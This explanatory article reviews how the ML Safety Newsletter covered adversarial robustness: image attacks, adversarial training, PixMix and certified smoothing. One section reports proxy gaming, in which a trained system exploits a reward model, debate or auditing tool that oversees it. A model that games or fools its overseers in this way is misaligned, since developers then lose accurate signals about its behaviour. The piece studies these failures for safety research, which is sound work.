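# Adversarial robustness in the ML Safety Newsletter, 2021 to 2024

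## The newsletter and why it counted robustness as a safety problem

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving correctly when its inputs are meant to mislead it or are unlike its training data. A classifier may recognise nearly every stop sign in a test set and still fail on one that a vandal has painted over or a traffic officer holds upside down. The ML Safety Newsletter, which Dan Hendrycks started in 2021 as a digest of technical research papers, treated robustness as one of four main problems in making AI safe.

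Hendrycks was then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and now directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does technical research and promotes safety among machine learning researchers. Robustness was Hendrycks's own field. The speaker biography for the talk *ML Safety* lists benchmarks for unfamiliar data among Hendrycks's work before CAIS.

### Authors, readers and dates

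In the first issue, the ML Safety Newsletter's *[MLSN #1]: ICLR Safety Paper Roundup*, Hendrycks called the newsletter part of a community building effort. It would cover empirical safety research and be "palatable to the broader machine learning research community". The word "palatable" suggests that Hendrycks expected these readers to need some persuading. Most entries describe a single paper in a paragraph or two, with little about AI catastrophe.

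Issues 1 to 4 of the ML Safety Newsletter open with "I am writing". By issue 7 the phrase had become "CAIS is writing", and issue 9 included the organisation's name in its greeting. Issue 9 also replaced "palatable" with "accessible" and announced a second, non-technical publication for a wider audience, the AI Safety Newsletter. The new byline brought little change in who wrote the technical newsletter, which CAIS's page for the AI Safety Newsletter still credits to Hendrycks. Reletter's directory entry for the *ML Safety Newsletter* counted 18 issues by mid-2026 and listed Alice Blair as co-author.

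Of the first ten issues, only 2, 8 and 10 have exact dates. Hendrycks, whose forum name is Dan H, posted issue 2, *[MLSN #2]: Adversarial Training* (2021). TW123 and Dan H (2023) posted *[MLSN #8]: Mechanistic interpretability, using law to inform AI alignment*, and Dan H's forum page gives the date of issue 10. The others can be dated to within about a season from their order and the deadlines they advertised.

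| Issue | Date | Leading subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autumn 2021 | Papers submitted to the ICLR conference |
| 2 | 9 December 2021 | Adversarial training |
| 3 | Early 2022 | Papers from the NeurIPS conference |
| 4 | Mid-2022 | Interpretability, less vulnerable proxies |
| 5 | Before 30 September 2022 | Prizes and competitions |
| 6 | Autumn 2022 | Transparency, certified robustness |
| 7 | Winter 2022–23 | "Lie detection" for language models |
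| 8 | 20 February 2023 | Interpretability, law, proxy gaming |
| 9 | Spring 2023 | Verifying training runs, security risks |
| 10 | 13 September 2023 | Attacks on language and vision models |

### Three basic terms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign. An attacker with access to the model can compute, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it slightly makes a mistake more likely, and change every pixel accordingly. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier now labels it a speed limit sign.

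The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, then ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ε is the budget and p specifies how to measure the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ₂ budget limits the alteration as a whole. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets each value shift by up to four steps. Such shifts are hard to see but can greatly reduce accuracy. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2023) cites results for DiffPure, a leading defence, which classified 74% of unaltered images correctly on the standard ImageNet collection but only 43% after attacks with a budget of 4/255.

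Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can happen without an attacker. For example, a model trained to recognise objects in photographs may fail on cartoons, origami or toys of the same objects. The test set ImageNet-Rendition contains images of this kind.

### The four-part scheme

The newsletter took its headings from a research agenda of September 2021. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. Nicholas Carlini worked at Google, and the other two authors were John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. Their short definitions of the other three parts run as follows:

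- Monitoring means detecting malicious use, checking predictions and finding functions in a model that nobody expected.
- Alignment means building models that represent human values, which are hard to specify, and optimise them safely.
- External safety means using machine learning against risks in how people handle these systems, such as cyberattacks.

In a later version, Hendrycks and colleagues renamed the last part "systemic safety". Issue 1 of the newsletter uses the old name and issue 5 the new one. Hendrycks also summarised the agenda for the Alignment Newsletter, a separate digest whose podcast edition came out on 20 October 2021. He wrote that the agenda was meant to make the case for safety to machine learning researchers at large, who were also the newsletter's audience.

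The first of the two halves of the agenda's robustness section concerns "Black Swans", rare events with extreme effects. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements and then to one another's reactions, erasing a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. Their everyday example is the stop sign, which may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and which a driver should sometimes ignore, for instance when it is printed on a shirt or fixed to an open gate. Each variant is rare, but there are very many of them, and a mistake can be fatal. Petabytes of driving data had not solved this problem. They also argue that human-level performance would not be enough, because the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 showed how badly groups of people cope with such events.

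They asked researchers for harder tests, with large "wild" shifts rather than mild ones, and for simulated worlds in which sudden shocks change everything that follows or a system's outputs feed back into its surroundings. They also wanted work on competent errors, where a system skilfully carries out the wrong plan, such as a digital assistant that can book and pay for flights but picks the wrong destination. They proposed remedies including unusual kinds of artificial training data and models that keep adapting after release, though an attacker can feed such models poisoned data.

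The second half covers deliberate threats. If a neural network screens for malware or intruders, the people it is meant to catch will change their behaviour to get past it, and defences were "struggling to keep pace with attacks". Hendrycks and colleagues thought the field had concentrated too much on small ℓp budgets. Malware can get past a detector without looking almost identical to a harmless program, and someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the picture. They therefore asked for work on attacks that people can see and on unforeseen adversaries, meaning attacks of a kind the defender did not prepare for. They also suggested more realistic settings, in which the attacker can only send queries to a hidden model, or in which the defender has several cameras to compare. They asked for better training methods and mathematical guarantees as well.

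The definition of robustness varied over the following year. The 2021 agenda names adversaries, unusual situations and Black Swan events. The ML Safety Newsletter's fifth issue, describing a safety workshop at the NeurIPS conference, uses the phrase "resilient to adversaries and unusual situations", but the organisers' call for papers mentions only adversaries. Since both texts describe the same workshop, the shorter wording is more likely an abbreviation than a change of view. The field's website, *ML Safety*, also lists both parts, as "Adversaries, Long Tails". The distinction still matters, since rare events are a concern for any machine in a dangerous place, while adversaries are also a concern because of how developers train AI systems to do what people want.

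### Why a learned proxy has to be robust

There is no formula for human approval, so developers collect examples of human judgements and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. It agrees with people fairly well on outputs like those in its training data, but it makes errors on other outputs, sometimes overestimating how much people would approve.

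The developers then train the main system to produce outputs that score highly on the proxy. The proxy's score is the true value plus an error, so a search for the highest score will find outputs whose true value is high and also outputs whose error is high. The more intensive the search, the more the second kind matters. An attacker of an image classifier also searches for inputs on which the model errs in a chosen direction, so the main system is in effect attacking the proxy, though nobody intended an attack and the system need not understand what it is doing. If the proxy is fragile, the score rises while the result gets worse, which the newsletter calls proxy gaming.

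Evidence for this argument appeared early in the newsletter. Issue 1 covered a study that found proxy gaming in simulations of traffic control, a COVID response and blood glucose management, and in an Atari game. Issue 4 described a partial remedy for design problems, where an optimiser looks for an object with some desired property. Using a proxy whose scores vary smoothly yields better designs. The closest match to the argument is in issue 8, which reported a study in which researchers let one model stand in for true human judgement, trained proxies to imitate it, and measured how far language models could over-optimise those proxies. Over-optimisation happened with reinforcement learning, and also when the researchers only sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest score. Because the study used a model in place of human judgement, the size of the effect with real people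 is less certain.

In issue 2, Hendrycks applied the same reasoning to safeguards. He described a filter that blocks unethical actions by game-playing agents, and added that it might restrain advanced agents if it became "highly reliable and adversarially robust". This argument for robustness is separate from the one about misuse, in which a person tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous help.

FAR.AI gave the fullest version of the argument in March 2023. It observed that most plans for aligning a main system rely on "helper" systems that train or check it. How risky a plan is depends on whether the main system can exploit the helper and whether anything rewards it for doing so.

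| Alignment method | Ability to exploit helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as AI debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

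FAR.AI stated that these ratings are subjective, but each has a reason. In the first two rows, the helper supplies the training signal, so training rewards the main system for fooling it. Human feedback can correct a reward model during training if people notice the trick in time. Reward models for text still gave high scores to gibberish, and developers had to add a penalty for straying too far from the original language model. Imitation avoids most of this because the system only has to match examples, but its performance is limited to near human level. In the amplification method, a model answers hard questions by querying copies of itself. It has no incentive to mislead them, but one bad answer can spread to the rest. The main system has little opportunity to exploit an auditing tool that gives no training signal, but if developers rerun training whenever a model fails the audit, the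 system gets repeated attempts to pass.

### Objections

FAR.AI reported that safety researchers commonly assume models will become robust on their own as they become more capable. It also gave two arguments for this view: training on broad data makes image classifiers harder to attack, and many current failures may happen simply because models aren't capable enough yet, which progress will fix.

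It contrasted this with its own team's attack on KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version in 97% of games. It still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, though about 2,000 are enough to make KataGo strongly superhuman. The result shows that a system can have both exceptional skill and serious weaknesses, even when it is designed entirely to resist opponents. Go is a narrow domain, however, and general systems could still do better. In a January 2024 forum comment, Dan H wrote that security is about extreme reliability, which "is not automatically provided by scaling". Two years later, issue 18 of the newsletter was still reporting new ways to automatically generate jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model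 to give answers it was trained to refuse.

The timing of a solution also matters, because one that arrives after transformative AI would come too late for the proxies that shape the first very powerful systems. FAR.AI guessed that there was a 20% chance of solving robustness before transformative AI, a 45% chance of solving it after, and a 35% chance of never solving it, where "solved" means that nobody can practically exploit a system to catastrophic effect. Measuring whether robustness improves faster or slower than capability as models grow would settle more of the dispute, but FAR.AI knew of no scaling law that showed this in 2023.

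Another worry is that safety work of this kind makes AI more capable and so brings the danger closer. The newsletter's writers raised this in issue 6 about a related topic, goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns the wrong goal from a correct training signal and pursues it competently in new conditions. They warned that work on this problem could improve models in general, and suggested choosing narrower targets, such as making models of human values robust "to unforeseen circumstances or optimizers".

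FAR.AI's figures give another reason to count adversarial robustness as a safety problem, because defences have so far made models less accurate. DensePure, a leading defence of 2022, correctly classified 84% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, a level that undefended models had reached in 2018. A developer who wants only capability has no reason to accept that loss. The argument is weaker for distribution shift. Issue 4 cited a finding that the apparent robustness of CLIP, OpenAI's model linking images and text, came mostly from the diversity of its training data, which every developer wants anyway.

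The last objection is that imperceptible changes to photographs seem far removed from catastrophe. Some robustness researchers have made similar criticisms. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 against dwelling on one simplified problem, and FAR.AI called image classification "a poor proxy for transformative AI". Both called for broader attacks on more capable systems. Hendrycks went further in the January 2024 comment, claiming that adversarial robustness and other security topics had a better record of relevance to existential risk than several favourites of the AI safety community, such as decision theory. The comment includes no measure to support this judgement.

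FAR.AI accepted the proxy argument but doubted that robustness research was the best response, because a great deal of work had already produced only modest gains. The Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, in *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings*, likewise described progress on defences as "extremely slow". FAR.AI was more hopeful about fault-tolerant alignment methods, which keep working even when the helper is exploitable. Far fewer researchers were working on these methods, though FAR.AI conceded that the idea needed more work.

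## Unfamiliar images and adversarial training, 2021 to early 2022

Hendrycks opened each of the first three issues with robustness, and most of the papers under that heading were about image classifiers. Two designs were competing at the time. A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture and builds up from local patterns. A Vision Transformer, introduced in 2020, cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and then relates every patch to every other using an operation called self-attention.

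### Discrete tokens

The lead paper of issue 1 addressed a weakness of Vision Transformers. Other researchers had found that spatial structure accounted for less than 3% of these models' performance gain, which suggested that the models recognised objects mainly by local texture. Texture can identify a cat in a photograph, where its fur is visible, but not in a line drawing.

In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) added a second, coarser description of each patch. They first trained an encoder and a codebook of 1,024 entries together on ImageNet, without labels. For a patch x, the encoder computes a vector zₑ(x) and picks the nearest codebook entry, the Vⱼ that minimizes ‖zₑ(x) − Vⱼ‖₂. The classifier receives this entry, called a discrete token, joined end to end with the ordinary pixel token. A small change to the patch usually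 leaves the nearest entry the same, and a choice among 1,024 entries cannot carry much fine detail. When Mao and colleagues converted discrete tokens back into pictures, the shapes of objects survived, but the decoder produced textures and lettering that were not in the originals.

In issue 1 of the ML Safety Newsletter, Hendrycks reported that accuracy on ImageNet-Rendition, the collection of cartoons, origami and toys, rose from 33.0% to 44.8%. The 44.8% matches the paper, but the 33.0% is the paper's score for a hybrid model that feeds a convolutional network's output into a Transformer. The ordinary Transformer scored 38.2% before the change, so its accuracy rose by 6.6 points, not 11.8. Hendrycks may have read the wrong row or worked from an earlier draft.

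The method also raised accuracy on sketches from 28.6% to 34.6%, and on ordinary ImageNet pictures slightly, from 78.7% to 79.5%. With discrete tokens alone, the model did even better on ImageNet-Rendition, at 48.8%, but worse on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that are hard for classifiers. Mao and colleagues wrote that, after training on a larger image collection, their method improved results on every robustness benchmark. At equal resolution, though, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 46.6% to 45.0% in their results.

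Hendrycks wrote, "Why this works so well is unclear." Mao and colleagues proposed that discrete tokens push the model towards shape and away from texture. They tested this by removing the position embeddings, which are numbers added to each token and a Vision Transformer's only information about where a patch came from. ImageNet accuracy fell by a relative 2.8% for the ordinary model and 29.2% for the new one, so the new model depends much more on layout. The test does not establish that this dependence produces the gains on unfamiliar images, so Hendrycks's caution was reasonable.

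### Adversarial training and its costs

Issue 2 was about adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs altered to fool it. In symbols, the developer looks for

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a training image, y for its correct label, δ for the alteration and ε for the perturbation budget. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximization selects the most damaging alteration within the budget for each image, and the outer minimization selects the parameters with the lowest average loss under those alterations.

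Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. They compute which direction raises the loss, take a small step that way, trim any change that exceeds the budget, and repeat. Each step needs an extra forward and backward pass through the network, which makes training slow.

An early paper reprinted in Hendrycks's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Safety* (2022), described adversarial training as the only defence that most researchers thought had held up over time. But in issue 2 of the ML Safety Newsletter, Hendrycks wrote that it "usually substantially reduces robustness in practical settings". The issue's brief explanation is that the adversary often overpowers the model. The formula for adversarial training suggests another reason, since it covers the worst small change to each pixel but includes no incentive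 to cope with fog, motion blur or cartoons. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues, which found that adversarial training can make models substantially worse on some corruptions of this kind.

### Pyramid adversarial training

The issue's lead paper, *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues, 2022), proposed a different alteration that combines small independent changes to each pixel with large changes such as brightening the whole picture. Large independent changes to every pixel would destroy the object in the picture, but brightening the whole picture leaves it recognisable.

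Herrmann and colleagues' attack changes an image at three scales, in blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, blocks of 16 by 16, and single pixels. Within a block, every pixel shifts by the same amount in a given colour channel. The attack limits each shift to 6/255, then multiplies it by 20 for the large blocks, 10 for the medium ones and 1 for single pixels. It can therefore brighten, darken or tint a large block by up to 120 steps out of 255, but can adjust each pixel separately by at most six.

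They made three other choices that affect the result:

- The loss combines the original image and the altered one, so the model keeps practising on normal pictures.
- The attack steers the model towards a random wrong label. When it simply pushed away from the correct label, the model learned to read the answer from the alteration itself.
- Training switches off random parts of the network, a standard technique called dropout, and the same parts are off for both versions of an image.

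The table gives their results for a medium-sized Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, which gives an error score for pictures damaged by noise, blur, weather and similar effects.

| Test | No adversarial training | Pixel attacks | Pyramid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 79.9 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet-Rendition | 38.2 | 45.4 | 47.7 |
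| ImageNet-Sketch | 29.1 | 34.4 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 17.5 | 19.2 | 23.0 |
| ImageNet-C (lower is better) | 52.5 | 47.7 | 45.0 |

With settings tuned for ImageNet-Rendition, the method reached 53.9%, compared with 48.8% for discrete tokens. But in the middle column, ordinary pixel attacks with the same recipe already provided about three quarters of the gain on ImageNet-Rendition, which complicates the newsletter's account. The pyramid mattered more for ImageNet-A and for accuracy on ordinary pictures. Without matched dropout, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to 79.4%.

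Hendrycks described the results as "strong robustness gains across the board". That is true of the distribution shifts in the table, but Herrmann and colleagues stated that they were not concerned with adversarial robustness. They used attacks to vary the training data, and their main results include no test of whether an attacker could still fool the finished model.

### Collecting errors by hand

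Text cannot be optimised through small continuous changes, but people can search for inputs that make a model fail. Issue 2 described a loop in which developers train a model, collect new examples that it gets wrong, add them to the training data and train again. An open question is whether many repetitions would make the model highly reliable.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), from Meta's AI laboratory and two universities, ran the loop for 20 rounds. They used natural language inference, a task in which a model judges whether a sentence follows from a passage. They limited the passages to ten paragraphs from old books so that a modest number of examples could cover the material thoroughly. Paid workers wrote sentences about a paragraph, saw the model's answer to each, and earned a bonus for every valid sentence that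 fooled it. In round 20, one worker fooled the model with the statement that Michael Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts, which did follow from the passage. At least three other workers checked each label.

Wallace and colleagues compared three ways of collecting the data, each with 550 new sentences per round. Some workers wrote without a model, some tried to fool a fixed model, and some tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. For the final test, experts wrote about 980 sentences on the same paragraphs, also without a model.

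For the first four rounds, the sentences written without a model gave the best results. After 20 rounds the order had reversed, and the model trained on sentences written to fool a constantly updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. The adversarial sentences were more varied and complex, with fewer accidental clues to the answer. Each cost about twice as much, but Wallace and colleagues still judged them better value.

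Hendrycks instead emphasised the loop's "sharply diminishing returns" and called it an impractical route to human-level reliability. The best model in the main experiment reached 84.4%, against 93.2% for people, even though it had trained on roughly 700 sentences about each paragraph. Wallace and colleagues had stopped at 20 rounds because performance was levelling off. They also tested the models on two other collections of inference problems. None of the three kinds of data gave a clear advantage there, and the models did about as well as the starting model.

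These figures support Hendrycks's pessimism, because ten fixed paragraphs are a much easier target than the open world. Wallace and colleagues concluded, more favourably, that adversarial collection is the better choice for large training sets, and Hendrycks agreed that it beats random collection. The issue suggested that this might be why companies such as Tesla use the loop. The experiment covered only one task and one main model, so it is uncertain how far the levelling off applies to other tasks.

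The result also bears on the filter for game-playing agents, a model trained on ethical judgements that Hendrycks hoped would become highly reliable. To test it, Hendrycks and co-workers marked morally significant events in the source code of text adventure games, and found that about 17% of the actions the games rewarded were immoral. If the result for natural language inference also holds for moral judgement, correcting such a filter's mistakes one by one would improve it but leave it well short of highly reliable.

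### Transformers against convolutional networks

Issue 2 had also noted that the winners of a competition on adapting to new kinds of images used an off-the-shelf Vision Transformer and no adaptation method. This raised the possibility that the choice of architecture accounted for most of their performance. Earlier comparisons had favoured Transformers, but some used a Transformer with 86 million parameters and a convolutional network with 25 million, or trained the two differently.

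*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021), the lead paper of issue 3, made a fairer comparison between ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and DeiT-S, a Transformer of similar size. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, ResNet-50 was 76.9% accurate and DeiT-S was 76.8% accurate. Without adversarial training, the accuracy of both fell to zero under a strong set of attacks with a budget of 4/255.

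After adversarial training with the same budget, the Transformer withstood 40.3% of attacks, while ResNet-50 withstood 32.3%. Bai and colleagues traced the difference to the activation function, an operation that a network applies to each number. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its graph has a sharp corner at zero. Transformers use GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. The corner makes gradients jump, and earlier work had found that this weakens adversarial training, which depends on gradients. With GELU in place of ReLU, ResNet-50 also withstood 40.3% of attacks. Adversarial training lowered both models' ordinary accuracy by about ten percentage points.

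Data augmentation, the practice of randomly varying training images, explained another apparent advantage of DeiT-S over ResNet-50. When attackers pasted a few textured patches onto images, DeiT-S classified 47.7% correctly and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But DeiT-S had been trained on images with pieces of other images pasted in, and similar training raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 52.4%.

The Transformer, DeiT-S, did better under distribution shift, however. It scored 12.2% on ImageNet-A, while ResNet-50 scored 6.3% even with the best training recipe Bai and colleagues could find. Training ResNet-50 to copy the Transformer's answers did not close the gap either. They concluded that the Transformer's self-attention architecture was responsible for its advantage.

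Hendrycks's summary in issue 3 of the ML Safety Newsletter follows the paper closely but overstates one point, describing Vision Transformers as "far more difficult to adversarially train". DeiT-S withstood only about 4% of attacks after the default training, but that training failed because it combined attacks with heavy data augmentation. Introducing the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes through the data solved the problem. ResNet-50's training also became unstable or collapsed when Bai and colleagues combined attacks with the Transformer's augmentation. The summary also doesn't mention that Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had proposed GELU in 2016.

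### PixMix

The other main robustness entry in issue 3 was PixMix, a method of data augmentation. Most methods of this kind crop, rotate or blend training pictures. PixMix adds pictures with intricate structure, on the theory that complexity is more useful than random noise. Hendrycks and Andy Zou, its joint lead authors, collected 14,230 fractals from an art website. They also gathered 4,700 feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular neurons in a network. The procedure for each training picture is as follows:

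1. With a probability of one half, apply an ordinary alteration such as a rotation.
2. Choose at random how many rounds of mixing to do, from none to four.
3. In each round, take either a freshly altered copy of the original picture or an image from the collection.
4. Blend it into the current picture by addition or multiplication, with random weights.
5. Train the model to give the original label to the result.

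Hendrycks and colleagues tested five kinds of reliability: robustness to corruptions, robustness to attacks, consistency, calibration and anomaly detection. Consistency is how rarely a model's answer changes between nearly identical frames of a video. Calibration is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy, so a well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Anomaly detection is recognising that a picture belongs to none of the known classes. The table gives their results on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes.

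| Measure | Standard training | Best rival method | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on corrupted pictures | 50.0 | 35.4 | 30.5 |
| Rate of changed answers | 10.7 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| Error under attack | 96.8 | 95.6 | 92.9 |
| Calibration error | 31.2 | 13.0 | 8.1 |
| Anomaly detection (higher is better; 50 is chance) | 77.7 | 90.3 | 89.3 |

The rival in each row is the competing method that did best on that measure. Four of the five competing augmentation methods did worse than standard training on at least one measure. The fifth, AugMix, which Hendrycks also helped develop, beat standard training on all five measures here but was worse at anomaly detection on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. PixMix beat standard training on every measure in both collections, which is why the newsletter said it had no major trade-offs. On ImageNet, PixMix cut the error score for corrupted pictures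 from 78.2 to 65.8 and slightly improved ordinary accuracy.

The newsletter also listed "adversaries" among the areas PixMix improved, without giving numbers. PixMix models still misclassified 92.9% of attacked CIFAR-100 images, with a perturbation budget of only 2/255. On ImageNet, the same attack reduced accuracy to zero for every method tested, and Hendrycks and colleagues left those results out of their tables. PixMix prepares a classifier well for bad weather and blurred lenses, but does not defend it against an attacker.

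Issue 3 presented PixMix without mentioning that it was Hendrycks's own work. Hendrycks had been more open in Issue 2, where he wrote "we" when describing the study of text adventure games. The newsletter often featured its authors' papers, and Hendrycks had also helped create ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Rendition, three of the tests that recur in these issues. Other groups used the same tests, so his role in creating them is no reason to doubt the PixMix results, but an outside reviewer might have been more likely to mention the 92.9%.

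### Follow-up studies, 2022 and 2023

Within a year, two of the researchers who had found that self-attention protects against distribution shift published evidence against it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, built convolutional networks that cut the image into patches, used larger filters, and had fewer activation and normalisation layers. These networks matched or beat Transformers on unfamiliar images without self-attention. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, compared recent models of both kinds and found no clear winner. Both kinds still relied too heavily on textures and backgrounds.

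The conclusion about attacks held up better. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that ordinary Vision Transformers resist attacks no better than convolutional networks and still need adversarial training. Bai and colleagues had blamed part of the Transformer's poor results on stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of updating a convolutional network's parameters, but Mo and colleagues found that adversarial training needed both this method and pretraining.

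The pyramid method can take up to seven times as much computation as standard training. To reduce this, Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed learning one pyramid pattern for the whole dataset instead of computing a new one for every image, in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*.

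## Guaranteed robustness and defences for text classifiers, mid-2022 to spring 2023

The ML Safety Newsletter stopped opening with robustness in 2022. Issue 4 put it third, after alignment and monitoring, and issues 6 to 9 also opened with one of those two subjects. Each of these five issues has only one full entry on robustness, while issue 7 has three each on alignment and monitoring. These robustness entries turned to mathematical guarantees for image classifiers and defences for models that read text.

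### Randomised smoothing

Developers usually test a defence by attacking it. If the attacks fail, the defence may be sound, or the attacks may have been too weak. Researchers later broke many defences that had passed such tests. Certified robustness instead offers a proof that, for a given input, no change within a stated size will alter the model's answer.

The main method for large images is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest possible guarantee for it. The procedure works with any classifier:

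1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify about 100 copies and note the most common label.
3. Classify a much larger batch, such as 100,000 copies, and count how often that label comes up.
4. From the count, calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of how often the label would come up in the long run.
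5. If p is above one half, give that label and a radius R. Otherwise, decline to answer.

With two classes, the radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 0.64. The label stays the same as long as the ℓ₂ norm of the attacker's change is below 0.64, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. With more than two classes, developers can group all the other labels into one class and use the same formula.

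To see why this works, suppose an attacker changes the picture x by δ. The noisy copies now form a cloud around x + δ instead of x, but the two clouds overlap heavily if δ is small compared with σ. All that the developer knows about the classifier is that it gives the winning label to at least a share p of the first cloud. Cohen and colleagues therefore worked out which classifier would suffer most from the shift. It divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, and gives the winning label to everything on x's side. For this classifier, the attack reduces the winning share to

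Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

The share stays above one half until ‖δ‖₂ equals σΦ⁻¹(p), when the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. In the example, a change of size 0.5 would at worst cut the share from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority. No other classifier loses more than this one, so the guarantee holds for any network.

### Adding a denoising step

Most classifiers are trained on clean pictures and do badly on noisy ones, which lowers p and shrinks the radius. Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by training their classifier on noisy pictures, but its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures was only 67%. In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, in which a separate model cleans each noisy copy so that an ordinary classifier can label it.

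Issue 6 of the ML Safety Newsletter reported a large improvement to this method. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined an existing classifier with an existing diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures, without further training. The only adjustment was to match the two kinds of noise. A diffusion model has a number α for each noise level, and the matching level is the one where σ² = (1 − α)/α.

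The table shows the percentage of ImageNet pictures that each method classified correctly with a guarantee at the given radius.

| ℓ₂ radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best earlier method | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.0 | 57.0 | 71.1 |
| 1.5 | 29.0 | 39.8 | 38.1 |
| 2.0 | 19.0 | 30.4 | 29.5 |
| 3.0 | 12.0 | 23.4 | 13.1 |

The newsletter's figure of 14 percentage points is the gain at radius 0.5 over the best earlier certified method of any kind. The gain over earlier denoised smoothing was 30 points. The newsletter left out the radius, which matters because the advantage is gone by 1.5. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they beat earlier methods up to a radius of 2, but one earlier method in their table scores slightly higher at both 1.5 and 2. Larger radii need heavier noise, and they suspected that the diffusion model then fills in details that belong to the wrong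 class.

Each row also uses the noise level that works best for it. The version that scored 71.1% at radius 0.5 correctly classified 82.8% of unaltered pictures, but had no guarantees at radius 1.

### Limits of the guarantee

A radius of 0.5 is small, since changing one pixel value by half its range is enough to reach it. The attacks on Transformers and convolutional networks in issue 3 could change every value by up to 4/255. On a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by that much gives an ℓ₂ norm of about 6, twice the largest radius in the table.

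The guarantee also covers only one way of measuring change, so it offers little protection against rotation or fog. Because the proof concerns only whether the label stays the same, a wrong label can have a radius too. The published percentages count only correct labels, but someone who receives a single certified answer cannot tell whether it is correct. Cohen and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker can stay inside the radius and make the vote so close that the system declines to answer.

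Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies and much larger models. They reported 1.5 seconds per image, so running all 10,000 copies for one certificate would take about four hours on a single processor. Producing a label without a certificate is much faster, and Cohen and colleagues did it in 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

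Later methods have raised certified accuracy. *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds another round of smoothing after the denoising, and gave the best certified results in a comparison with eight other methods. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised pictures and the clean ones that the classifier learned from. Carlini and colleagues had already reduced this mismatch by retraining one classifier on denoised images, which raised its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8% on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. The 2025 method trains on the most troublesome mismatches and set a new record for diffusion-based smoothing. Both methods still depend on classifying many noisy copies.

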